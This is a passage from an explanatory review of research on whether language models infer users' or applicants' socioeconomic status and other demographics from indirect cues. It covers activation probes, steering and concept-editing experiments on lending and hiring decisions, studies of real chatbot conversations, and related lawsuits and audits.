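| Gemma 2 9B | 19% → 66% | 77% → 86% | 8% → 60% | 92% → 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 69% → 85% | 31% → 77% |

Gemma's figure of 86% for low status is weak evidence that it made an inference, because the probe gave the same answer in 77% of neutral conversations. The correct answer for those was "no information", which the probe almost never gave, even though it had been perfect on the introductions. After six rounds of chat, the activations were evidently too different from the ones it was trained on. The rise from 19% to 66% for high status is better evidence of an inference.

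OLMo's results show that a model can respond to stereotypes even when a probe finds nothing. The probe never detected status, but talk of interests stereotypically associated with poor people raised the share of conversations in which "low" was the less surprising word from 31% to 77%.

*Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Potes Velasco, Pérez Ladino and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti that probed for gender, race and socioeconomic status from indirect cues and reached a best AUC of 0.995. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. Given Garg's results, this score needs to be compared with a text floor. The models in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study also refused over 98% of direct questions about demographics, so a model's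 refusal to answer is weak evidence of what its activations contain.

A researcher can also use the activations to measure something that should not depend on class, rather than class itself. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) measured the model's estimate of its user's expertise. They averaged the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", subtracted the average for sentences by novices, and used the resulting direction as a scale of expertise. They then added "high income" or "low income" to work-related questions and measured how far the activations moved along the scale.

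The income labels shifted the expertise score, although not always in favour of the rich. Gemma-2-9B gave low-income users a high score. Race and gender often changed the internal scores but hardly changed the reading level of the answers, while income changed both. A test of the answers alone would therefore have detected the class difference and missed most of the racial ones. The prompts stated the user's own income, so the results don't show what a model would infer from a school or a parent's job.

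Buckmann and colleagues' results suggest that models' internal states contain more information about local areas than their written answers do. A linear model trained on a Llama model's activations usually matched or beat the Llama model's written answers about American counties, German districts and other regions. Its advantage was largest for obscure statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue. The researchers tested the linear model on whole states left out of training, so it couldn't succeed just by learning which states are poor. Because these statistics describe places, they can be misleading about individuals, such as an applicant from a poor county whose family is rich.

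No published probe appears to target caste, though good labels exist. Dasanaike points out that India reserves some parliamentary seats by law for members of Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes, so these members' categories are on record. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) also finds that caste surnames are more common in Bihar than in Rajasthan, so a program that only matches words would probably score higher in Bihar. Once it had seen several people called Paswan, it would classify the next one correctly, so a high probe score would prove little in Bihar and more in Rajasthan.

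### Reading activations without a list of labels

A probe detects only the attributes in its training labels, so researchers also use sparse autoencoders to search more widely. These secondary networks break down each set of activations into a few active features from a very large list, and researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) reports features in Gemma-2 models that responded to phrases such as "African American" but also to "incarceration". An ordinary probe for race would have returned a score without revealing that association. There seems to be no published equivalent for class or wealth.

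*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) traced social bias, including class bias, to individual neurons and found most of them in the model's top layers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes did best in the middle layers. The two results are compatible because a model could infer someone's status in its middle layers and apply the stereotype only near the output. An audit that probed a single layer could miss the inference.

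Some researchers train a second language model to answer questions about another model's activations. Choi and colleagues trained such a decoder on 74 user attributes, then tested it on others, including gender. It identified users' stated gender with 61% accuracy, compared with 56% when they asked the original model directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends the approach to general questions. Huang, Choi and colleagues trained assistants to predict a model's behaviour from its activations in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025). An auditor could ask such a system what sort of family the model has inferred for Tranter, without first building a probe for class.

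An oracle's positive and negative answers both need checking. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so "nothing about class" may be a fault in the oracle. These systems also make things up, so an oracle could invent a working-class childhood. Potes Velasco and colleagues tested one that writes free descriptions of activations by giving the original model prompts with a single subtle hint that the user was Colombian. By the end of the prompt, seven of nine descriptions mentioned a nationality, but only one of them named Colombia. Other descriptions in the study named Spain, Turkey or Canada.

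### A better probe for family background

Another of Garg's comparisons shows what convincing evidence would look like. Earlier researchers had trained a probe on sentences about which of two numbers is larger, to separate true statements from false ones, then tested it on Spanish–English translations. The probe scored 0.97, while a text classifier with the same training scored 0.49, no better than guessing, because wording that reveals the answer in one set doesn't help in the other.

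The same approach should work for class, with the probe trained on surnames and tested on schools and relatives. The tester would start with the Tranter record, remove the school, postcode and father's job, and make a copy for each of a hundred upper-class surnames and a hundred ordinary ones. Everything else would stay the same, including the recruiter's instructions. The tester would record the activations at the last word before the model's decision, and the prompt would contain no question about class. As in a matched-pair test, the tester would ask the model about the surnames separately and drop any that it doesn't associate with a class.

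The first test uses surnames left out of training. Double-barrelled names are more common among the upper class, so a text classifier could still learn to use the hyphen in a name like "Fairfax-Lyle". If the text floor were 0.70 and the probe scored 0.85, U would be (0.85 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or 0.5.

In the second test, every record has the same neutral surname and only the school varies. In the third, only the father's job varies. A text classifier trained on surnames should score close to 0.5 on both. If the probe scored 0.74 on schools against a floor of 0.50, U would be 0.24/0.50, or 0.48, and spelling could not explain the probe's score. The tester should check the floor instead of assuming it, because misleading cues can push it far below chance, where U has no sensible meaning. One of Garg's text classifiers, trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, got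 every answer wrong.

For relatives, the tester can keep the words the same and change only who does which job:

- "My father is a surgeon and his neighbour is a cleaner."
- "My father is a cleaner and his neighbour is a surgeon."

A program that counts single words can't tell these sentences apart. A probe that consistently gives the first applicant the higher status must be using information about which job belongs to the father.

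The most likely alternative explanation is that a probe trained on grand surnames responds to prestige of any kind, which might also let it separate famous schools from obscure ones. The tester could run it on records that differ in prestige but not in family background, such as a paper in *Nature* and one in a little-known journal. If the probe separates those equally well, it isn't specific to family background. Testing it on rare surnames without status would show whether it reacts to unfamiliarity.

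The number of different cues limits the precision of all these tests, however many records the tester makes from them. If the probe classifies 14 of 20 schools correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 0.48 to 0.85, which includes chance accuracy. If it classifies 70 of 100 correctly, the interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.78.

If the probe works on new surnames but not on schools, the model may still infer class from schools and encode it differently. The tester should then train a second probe on schools and test it on other schools and on surnames. If it works on the schools but not the surnames, that would suggest that the model has no single representation of family background, and that an audit would need a separate probe for each kind of cue.

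## Changing internal states to see whether decisions change

A probe can find information in a model's activations, but it can't show whether the model uses that information, because later layers may respond to something else. To test this, researchers change the activations while the model reads an application and check whether its decision changes. If altering only the part of the activations that differs between upper-class and ordinary surnames makes the model advance an applicant named Tranter instead of rejecting him, that part can affect the decision.

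Researchers can add a direction to a model's activations (steering), copy activations from one application to another, or remove the average difference in activations between two groups. Nearly all the published experiments on decisions about applicants concern race or gender.

### Steering mortgage decisions

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann of the Bank of England gave 1,500 matched pairs of mortgage applications to Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model with 48 layers. In each pair, one name suggested a Black applicant and the other a White applicant. The model had to answer A to approve or B to deny.

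The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name. By the usual formula for matched pairs, the 90% interval for the gap runs from about −0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, so the model would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of one point.

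The names still left a trace inside the model. Tripathy and Buckmann recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, where the model is about to answer, and averaged the difference within pairs at every layer:

μ = average of (h for the Black name − h for the White name),

where h is the list of activations at that layer. The length of this difference vector rose from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. The rise is less dramatic than it sounds. At layers 24 and 46 alike, the difference was about 1% of the size of the activations themselves, so most of the growth between those layers seems to come from the activations getting larger overall.

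To test whether the difference could affect decisions, they added multiples of it to the activations:

new h = h + d × α × μ.

Here d is +1 to steer towards the Black average and −1 to steer towards the White average, and α is the steering strength, which ranged from 5 to 40. The experiment used 100 random pairs, in which the model had approved 32 of the applications with White names. Steering towards the Black average at a strength of 40 in layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all 32 approvals into denials. It had little effect in early and late layers.

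The effect was also one-sided, since steering a rejected application with a Black name towards the White average rarely produced an approval. In Qwen2.5-14B, an Alibaba model that also approved both groups equally, steering instead worked best on applications with Black names, and in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering did not reliably reverse decisions. At the layers where steering had an effect, the model put less than half its probability on the letters A and B, a sign that it was no longer answering coherently.

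Tripathy and Buckmann then took difference vectors from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals when multiplied by only 10. They conclude that the late layers still carry a racial signal relevant to the decision, and that the model has learned to suppress its influence. But the late vectors are much longer, so adding ten times the vector from layer 46 may be a larger change than adding forty times the vector from layer 24.

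The same issue affects a placebo test, in which difference vectors made from two sets of White names, or two sets of Black names, reversed far fewer approvals. This suggests that an arbitrary change of name would not have the same effect. But these vectors were shorter, so at a given strength they changed the model's internal state less. A fairer placebo would scale them to the same length as the vectors they are compared with.

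Sparse autoencoders at four layers revealed no feature for race. The features that differed most between the two sets of names had no evident racial meaning. Information about race may be spread across many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small to isolate it. The difference vector may also contain other things the names suggest, possibly including family background.

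### Potential use and actual use

These results show that amplifying information linked to race can change Gemma's mortgage decisions, but not that the model uses this information without that intervention.

The main difficulty is that the steering was stronger than an ordinary change of name. A strength of 1 shifts the activations by the average difference between the groups, so it would correspond roughly to an ordinary change of name, but Tripathy and Buckmann tested nothing between 0 and 5. At 40, the added vector was about 40% of the size of the activations. The matched pairs already show the effect of an ordinary change of name. Of the 409 applications that Gemma approved under a White name, it denied 12 (3%) under the matched Black name.

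Large changes to a model's activations can put it in states that it never reaches by itself. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested this with simple questions, such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering the activations in a straight line produced patterns of answers far from the model's normal ones. *Why Steering Works* (2026) gives a formula in which the output gets worse as steering moves the activations further from their usual range.

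*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that steering can also change a decision through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Suppose one part of the activations varies with the applicant's name but has no effect on the answer, while another part could affect the answer but never varies. Steering along a direction that mixes the two can carry the variation between names into the second part and change the decision, even though names had no influence on it before.

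Adding a random vector to a model's internal state can also change its answers. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, steered three open models towards different beliefs about their user, such as the user's gender or education. Random vectors of the same size as the steering vectors changed 13% of the answers in Llama-3.1-8B and 27% in Qwen3-8B. The mortgage study had no similar control, so it is hard to say how many of its 32 reversals depended on race.

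Thirty-two approvals are enough to show that reversals were common under this prompt, but too few to compare strong applicants with borderline ones. The model denied more than two thirds of the applications, many of them with poor credit scores. Those denials may simply have been harder to reverse, which could explain the one-sidedness.

Copying activations avoids the problem of choosing a strength. A researcher runs the model on two applications, then copies all the activations in one layer from one run into the other. The remaining layers do exactly what they would have done with the other application, so the decision changes by exactly as much as if the text had changed. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use this as a reference for experiments that change only part of the activations. They prove that when researchers split the activations into parts at right angles to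 each other, then to a first approximation

effect of the whole = effect of one part + effect of the rest.

If copying one part raises an applicant's score by 3 points and copying everything raises it by 1, the rest must be lowering it by 2. The 3-point rise is larger than the change the model produces when it reads the other application. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a program to find an influential part, they found such excesses at most of the places they tested. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the program to match the effect of copying everything instead of rewarding it for larger effects.

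By this reference, the names had almost no net effect on Gemma's mortgage decisions. But two opposing effects could be cancelling out, for instance if Black names led the model to lower its estimate for one reason and raise it for another. Copying only the racial part of the internal state between matched applications, without scaling it, would test for this.

A potential effect still matters to a lender, because a change to the prompt or the model could make it actual. Tripathy and Buckmann found instructions that never mentioned race but led Gemma to approve fewer applicants with Black names. They also trained the model to reject such applicants by adding fewer than 6,000 parameters to its 12 billion. The training result is weaker evidence of a hidden bias than the result from the instructions, because a model that could tell the names apart but had no such bias could probably learn to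 reject these applicants as easily.

### Steering within the normal range

An auditor can limit how far they steer a model's activations to the range that ordinary text produces. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) first moved the activations for each record to a neutral point, then steered them in small steps, going only as far as activations varied across a set of ordinary sentences.

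Cyberey and colleagues used steering to test Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 German credit profiles. When the profile stated the applicant's gender, the model's probability of "bad credit" was only 0.7 points lower for women than for men, whereas steering gave a difference of 5.1 points. To check these figures, they replaced the gender label with first names. With names that American parents give only to girls or only to boys, the difference was 4.3 points, close to the steering estimate. It fell to 1.3 points when they also included names for which up to a tenth of bearers are of the other sex. Steering had therefore pointed to an effect that the gender label missed, but the effect appeared in full only with the most strongly gendered names.

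Steering changed little else about how the models judged credit. The influence of other entries, such as credit history, shifted by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with up to 0.07 when the researchers inserted names.

The results for race are harder to interpret. In a task about criminal trials, steering towards the Black side raised conviction rates in all four models, but stating that the defendant was Black lowered them. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal text, the estimated effect was +19.7 points from steering and −14.7 from stating race. A second steering vector, made from different texts, gave +4.6. The original vector came from differences in dialect, so its effect may partly reflect a reaction to how people write. An auditor who used only steering could have reported a large penalty for Black defendants and missed that stating their race had the opposite effect.

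### Removing a direction with affine concept editing

Removing information tests actual use more directly than adding it does. If a model never uses race, removing information about race from its activations shouldn't change its decisions, unless the edit also damages something else.

Karvonen and Marks tried this in their hiring experiment, where realistic details about the employer had produced racial gaps of up to 12 points. Their method, affine concept editing, moves every activation to a neutral position between two groups. They took the groups from short invented decision prompts, not from the résumés, and followed these steps at each layer.

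1. They averaged the activations for each group, for example prompts about White people and prompts about Black people.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number in the result by its usual spread, and rescaled the list to a length of 1. This gives a direction, u.
3. They calculated where each group's average falls along u, then took the midpoint:

   b = ½ (White average·u + Black average·u).

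4. While the model read a résumé, they moved each set of activations, v, to that midpoint:

   new v = v − (v·u − b)u.

The term v·u is the position of the activations along the direction u. Suppose the White average is at 6 and the Black average is at 2, so that b, the midpoint, is 4. The edit moves a résumé at 5.5 back by 1.5 and one at 3 forward by 1, so both end up at 4. Everything at right angles to u stays the same. Karvonen and Marks made this edit for race and gender at every layer and every position in the text.

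The midpoint matters because zero may lie far from any position the model normally uses. When the researchers set the position to zero instead, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers.

The edit reduced racial and gender gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1 point. It also worked when the résumés had no names and mentioned only a college, even though the directions came from names and pronouns. This makes it more likely that the models represent race similarly whether they infer it from a name or a college. The result is also better evidence than the mortgage result that the models actually use race and gender in their decisions, because the edit moved activations to a point between the groups instead of far outside them. Repeating the edit along random directions would show how much of the reduction is specific to the race and gender directions.

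The table shows the side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | MMLU score | Share accepted, bare prompt | Share accepted, Meta context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 87% → 86% | 40% → 33% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95% → 95% | 80% → 79% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 93% → 95% | 83% → 87% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 86% → 85% | 54% → 67% |

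The loss on the general test ranged from 0.1 to 3.7 points. Karvonen and Marks say that the changes in acceptance under the Meta context mainly reflect the correction of bias, but that can't explain the full increase for Gemma-3 12B, which accepted 13.5 points more applicants after the edit. Its racial gap had been about 10 points. Raising the acceptance rate for White applicants to the rate for Black applicants would have added only about 5 points to the overall rate, and closing the gender gap, which was generally smaller, would have added less. The edit therefore seems to have made the model more lenient as well as less biased. An employer would have to reset its cut-off after applying the edit.

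### A race edit that transferred poorly

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models made university admission and hiring decisions about invented applicants whose names suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or White. Gemma favoured White and Asian names.

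Nguyen and Tan trained a program to find the part of the activations that carries race, using a method called distributed alignment search rather than comparing group averages. The program copied part of the activations from one applicant's run into another's, then adjusted which part it copied until the decision matched the one the model would have made if the applicants had swapped names. In Gemma, the part they used took up 500 of the 2,048 dimensions at one layer, and copying it gave the intended decision up to 85% of the time.

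To reduce bias, they replaced this part with its average across applicants of all races. Bias, measured as the spread of decisions across the four racial groups, fell by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. In admissions, the edit also reversed the gap between Black and White names, raising acceptance from 50% to 63% for Black names and lowering it from 62% to 57.5% for White names. Deleting the part reduced bias in admissions but made Gemma reject every job applicant. Deleting 500 random dimensions also made Gemma reject every job applicant.

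The admissions edit carried over fairly well to hiring, where it cut bias by 63%. It failed when the same admissions details appeared as a bulleted list instead of in sentences, with the edited model accepting only about 4% of applicants, down from 41%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the edit reduced bias, but so did replacing all the activations at that layer with their average. In Llama, averaging the racial part reduced bias by 32% in admissions, but it didn't work in hiring and transferred even less well.

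The training method may be one reason. It selects whatever changes the decisions on a particular prompt, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that this kind of training favours parts whose effects are larger than those the model itself produces. Karvonen and Marks used plain group averages, calculated without reference to any decision. They also edited larger models at every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last position in the prompt, so comparing the two experiments can't show which of these differences mattered.

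### What a direction for family background would need

No published work seems to have identified a direction in a model's internal states for an applicant's family background, or tested whether steering or removing one changes decisions in hiring, lending or admissions. The closest work concerns the socioeconomic status of the person using a chatbot. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues used their probes to steer Llama-2-Chat-13B towards treating the user as rich or poor. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the two types of user on 97% of 30 questions. When a user asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot offered direct and connecting flights, but after it was steered towards low status, it said there were no direct flights.

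These directions may not isolate status. When Holmov and colleagues steered Llama, its answers about the chosen attribute changed 78% of the time, but so did 37% of its answers about the user's other attributes. Making a model neutral about status may be even harder. Neplenbroek and colleagues could steer models towards a group that the user had named, but when they steered towards "no information", the models' advice and stories generally mentioned the stereotyped group more often.

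To find a direction for family background, a researcher needs two sets of applications that differ only in background. The invented college applicants from Nghiem and colleagues could be grouped by their overall index of family status, but the richer applicants also tend to have better grades. The difference between the group averages would therefore include grades as well as background, and moving every applicant to the midpoint would remove part of the academic record. The researcher would have to match the groups on grades first, or write pairs that differ only in the father's job.

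The training examples should also include subtle cues. Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on explicit statements about the user had F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar statements, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. A direction built from sentences such as "my father works in a warehouse" could likewise miss what the model infers from a postcode.

Some models may not distinguish the groups well enough for steering to work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the two groups' activations are clearly separate. If a model hardly distinguishes Tranter from Fairfax-Lyle, the direction between them will be mostly noise. Family background may also need more than one direction, because an old surname, a rich family and educated parents don't always go together.

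The researcher could then test whether the model uses the background direction by making two copies of the Tranter record, one in which the father is a warehouse operative and one in which he is a surgeon. Both copies need to have the same number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads, so that their positions line up. Suppose the surgeon version scores 4 points higher. Copying a whole layer's internal state from the surgeon version into the other would also raise the score by 4. The researcher would next copy only the value along the background direction, without scaling it up or down.

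- A rise of about 4 points would suggest that the direction carries most of the effect.
- A rise near 0 would mean that the effect depends on some other part of the activations.
- A rise of 9 points would mean that the rest of the activations pulls the score down by about 5, so the figure would overstate the effect of the father's job.

Finally, the researcher would move both records to the midpoint and check that the 4-point gap closes. The overall acceptance rate and the effect of the grades should stay about the same, and edits along random directions should leave the gap in place.

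## Evidence from real users and deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far used invented records, or real ones in which researchers changed a single detail. Real people supply many cues at once, in combinations that a tester might not think of. Someone who asks a chatbot what salary to request may have just asked it about cheap flights, in a writing style that hints at their level of education. Studies of real conversations show how much these combinations matter.

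These studies lack a controlled comparison because real users differ in what they ask as well as in who they are, and either difference could explain a gap between groups. Most of the data are also private, because companies hold the conversations and employers hold the job applications.

### Two studies of the same conversations

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 conversations between about 1,400 people and 21 language models. Participants reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, education and other characteristics. The researchers added a new question to the end of each conversation, as the user's next message, and had Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answer it. The questions all had right answers that did not depend on who was asking. They were about whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what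 rights the user had in a legal dispute, whether the user qualified for an American benefit, what starting salary to request, and the facts on a politically charged subject.

In some of these areas, answers to Black and White users, or to women and men, differed significantly on more than half of the questions. Both models suggested lower salaries to non-White users than to White users with the same qualifications. They also told women that they qualified for benefits less often than they told men. The largest average salary gap was just over $400.

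The share of questions with a significant difference is a poor guide to the size of the effect, because with so many conversations even small differences can be significant. For the medical and legal questions, Kearney and colleagues also picked the ones on which each model was least certain, where a small influence is most likely to show. The gaps between ethnic groups may reflect country as much as race, because most of the Black participants came from Africa and the analysis of ethnicity did not control for region.

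In June 2026, *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* repeated much of this work with three other models and focused on the size of the gaps. It added the Community Alignment Dataset, which contains 26,521 English conversations with 1,220 people in India and the United States. Where groups differed significantly, suggested salaries for the two most distant groups were $342 apart on average and $883 at most. For yes-or-no questions, the average gap ranged from 0.7 percentage points in law to 2.2 in benefits, and the largest gap was 4.9. Individual conversations varied far more, by up to $20,000 in salary and 50 percentage points in the other areas.

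Kearney and colleagues call the models "extremely sensitive" to identity, while the later study calls the differences minimal, yet the two studies found salary gaps of similar size. A $400 gap on a salary of $80,000 is half of one per cent. Whether that matters depends on how large a gap one is willing to accept, and neither study set a limit in advance.

Neither dataset records the jobs or incomes of participants' parents. The closest characteristic is the participant's own education, which showed some of the smallest gaps.

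### Topic or group?

The 2026 study compared the influence of topic and group by measuring how far apart the model's answers were for pairs of PRISM users. The table gives the average difference in the salaries Gemma 3 12B suggested.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| **Same group** | $1,483 | $1,677 |
| **Different groups** | $1,508 | $1,681 |

A change of topic added $173 to $194 to the difference between two users' suggestions, while a change of group added only $4 to $25. Two users with the same topic and group still received suggestions almost $1,500 apart, so most of the variation had other sources. One reason may be that PRISM sorts conversations into only 22 topics, so conversations with the same label can be quite different.

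Most conversations in the Community Alignment Dataset began with one of 560 ready-made prompts, so its labels are finer. A regression on topics, writing style and user characteristics explained 78% of the variation in the salaries that Llama 3.1 8B suggested. Earlier talk of luxury travel raised the suggested salary, while talk of budget travel or job hunting lowered it.

This is the closest these studies come to showing an effect of class. A user who has asked about cheap hotels may be told to request less money for the same job. However, most participants in this dataset did not choose their opening prompt, so a question about cheap hotels was hardly evidence of how much money they had. The result shows how the model responds to the topic. To learn whether this response disadvantages poorer users, a researcher would need conversations whose topics users chose themselves.

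PRISM participants had more choice of topic, and their topics varied by group. For example, younger users talked more about job hunting, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary suggestions. But across both datasets, adding topics to the regressions reduced the influence of user characteristics by a median of only 15%, so topics seem to act as proxies for groups to a limited extent.

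### Recovering users' characteristics from real chats

The same researchers gave 7,481 PRISM conversations to Kimi K2.6, a large reasoning model, and asked it to choose the user's group for seven characteristics. The table compares its F1 scores, out of 100, with those from guessing at random and from always choosing the most common group.

| Characteristic | Random guess | Most common group | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi minus most common group |
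|---|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 50.0 | 58.9 | 70.4 | +11.5 |
| Gender | 33.3 | 49.8 | 58.6 | +8.8 |
| Marital status | 25.0 | 59.3 | 58.3 | −1.0 |
| Religion | 25.0 | 59.9 | 58.8 | −1.1 |
| Age | 33.3 | 52.8 | 50.5 | −2.3 |
| Ethnicity | 25.0 | 73.2 | 68.4 | −4.8 |
| Education | 33.3 | 59.7 | 33.0 | −26.7 |

Kimi did better than random guessing on everything except education, but it did better than always guessing the most common answer only on gender and English proficiency. It named large groups, such as men and native speakers, too often. The researchers had turned off its extended reasoning to save computing costs, so the test may understate what the model can do.

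Probes on Gemma and Llama also performed modestly. In some later layers they beat both baselines for nearly every characteristic, but their best F1 scores were around 40 with all the groups as options and around 70 with two groups of equal size. The dashboard probes had scored above 90% on conversations that models wrote while playing a type of user, so real people evidently reveal much less about themselves.

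As with dialect, a user's mention of cheap hotels could still lead a model to recommend a lower salary without inferring the user's class. The poor result for education may also not apply to job applications, because PRISM conversations average about three and a half exchanges and rarely include personal details, whereas an application usually names a school and an address.

### OpenAI's study of names in ChatGPT

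A developer can run controlled comparisons on real requests because it has the conversations and controls what its model receives. ChatGPT can store a user's first name and use it in later chats. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) took the first message from real chats and generated new answers to it under different names. They left out later messages because those depend on the chatbot's earlier answers.

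Another language model then compared the answers. If Mary and John make the same request and the chatbot suggests nursing to Mary and medicine to John, the pair counts as a harmful stereotype. Some of these pairs will occur by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed pairs, in which John gets nursing and Mary gets medicine.

The study covered six models, 66 common tasks and millions of chats. Answer quality did not differ significantly by gender or race. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs overall, but open-ended tasks produced more of them. GPT-3.5-turbo's rate was above 2% when it wrote stories, while every other model stayed below 1% on every task. Ratings for racial stereotypes were mostly lower, though human raters agreed less with the model's judgements about race.

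These low rates are better evidence about ordinary chatbot use than results from invented prompts would be, but they provide little evidence about class, because the names represented only two genders and four racial groups. The wording of each request also stayed the same, so the method could not detect effects of what different people ask or how they write. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that information other than names probably matters. The study also examined how a chatbot treats its users, not how it treats people they ask about, such as an applicant like Tranter.

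Outsiders can't repeat the study because the chats are private, but Eloundou and colleagues published how OpenAI's models receive a user's profile so that others could run similar tests.

OpenAI still uses the test, but in a narrower form. Its July 2026 report on the GPT-5.6 models compares only male and female names, using just over 600 prompts chosen because they had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o-mini, an older model. OpenAI describes these prompts as about ten times harder than normal traffic. The test may still understate bias in newer models, whose worst failures could come from different prompts.

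### A remembered childhood

Some assistants also store facts from earlier chats, so a passing remark about a poor childhood could affect later answers. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit showing that assistants store such facts without the user asking.

Fang and colleagues imitated this feature rather than testing a deployed one. They put a single line, such as "I grew up poor" or "I grew up wealthy", before open-ended questions about topics such as work, money and relationships. They kept only questions where the asker's identity should make no difference. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote out their reasoning in steps, and another model labelled each step with the kind of value it appealed to, such as preventing harm or personal growth.

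The researchers then aligned these labels with the ones for the same question without the added line. One of their two measures divides the number of mismatches by the length of the longer sequence, so a change to one step in four scores 0.25. All ten kinds of personal detail they tested changed the reasoning more than meaningless additions such as "Okay" did, with effects ranging from about 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations.

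That does not show that any model treated users worse for having grown up poor. Fang and colleagues compared the models' reasoning with and without each personal line, but did not compare lines about poverty with lines about wealth. Lines about tattoos or a birthmark also changed the reasoning, so part of the effect may occur because any personal remark distracts the model. The socioeconomic status category also mixed lines about childhood wealth with lines such as "I am popular". The study measured stated reasoning, and the final answers often remained plausible. A better test for family background would compare the models' final advice after "I grew up poor" with their advice after "I grew up wealthy".

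An earlier study by the same group, *The Personalization Trap* (2025), did use contrasting profiles. Fifteen models took tests of emotional understanding with either an advantaged or a disadvantaged user in memory, and they interpreted the same scenarios differently depending on the user. But contrasts like the study's example of a single mother with two jobs and a wealthy executive change family circumstances and occupation as well as income.

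### Lawsuits, settlements and published audits

The legal case closest to family background involved a lender's scoring model, not a language model. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's automated underwriting put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the cohort default rate of each applicant's college. This rate is the share of a college's former students who default on federal loans within a few years of starting repayment.

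A college's default rate describes other people who went there, and it partly reflects how much money their families had. Two borrowers with the same income and credit history could get different decisions because their colleges have different default rates. The state's argument concerned race, since American lending law does not protect family background as such. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on the allegation.

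A better-known case, Mobley v. Workday, is still undecided. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, according to Sellers (*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). Claims under California law can also proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

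More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject wider classes of applicants. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three disputed features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Press accounts of the case do not identify any of these features as a language model.

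Workday's arguments show how hard it is to study such a system from outside. The company contends there is no evidence that its features scored most of the 15,000. The data it handed over contain no ages, so the applicants' expert did not analyse age. Data that lack even ages are very unlikely to include parents' occupations.

Workday also notes that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most job applications fail anyway. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, 83% of the job advertisements led to no reply for any applicant. A useful test would compare success rates at the two groups of employers for similar applicants and jobs.

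New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the results of a yearly bias audit. The audits compare selection rates or scores by sex and race, not by family background. The law covers many kinds of software, so the audited tool may be a language model or a much simpler program. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, but that a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement.

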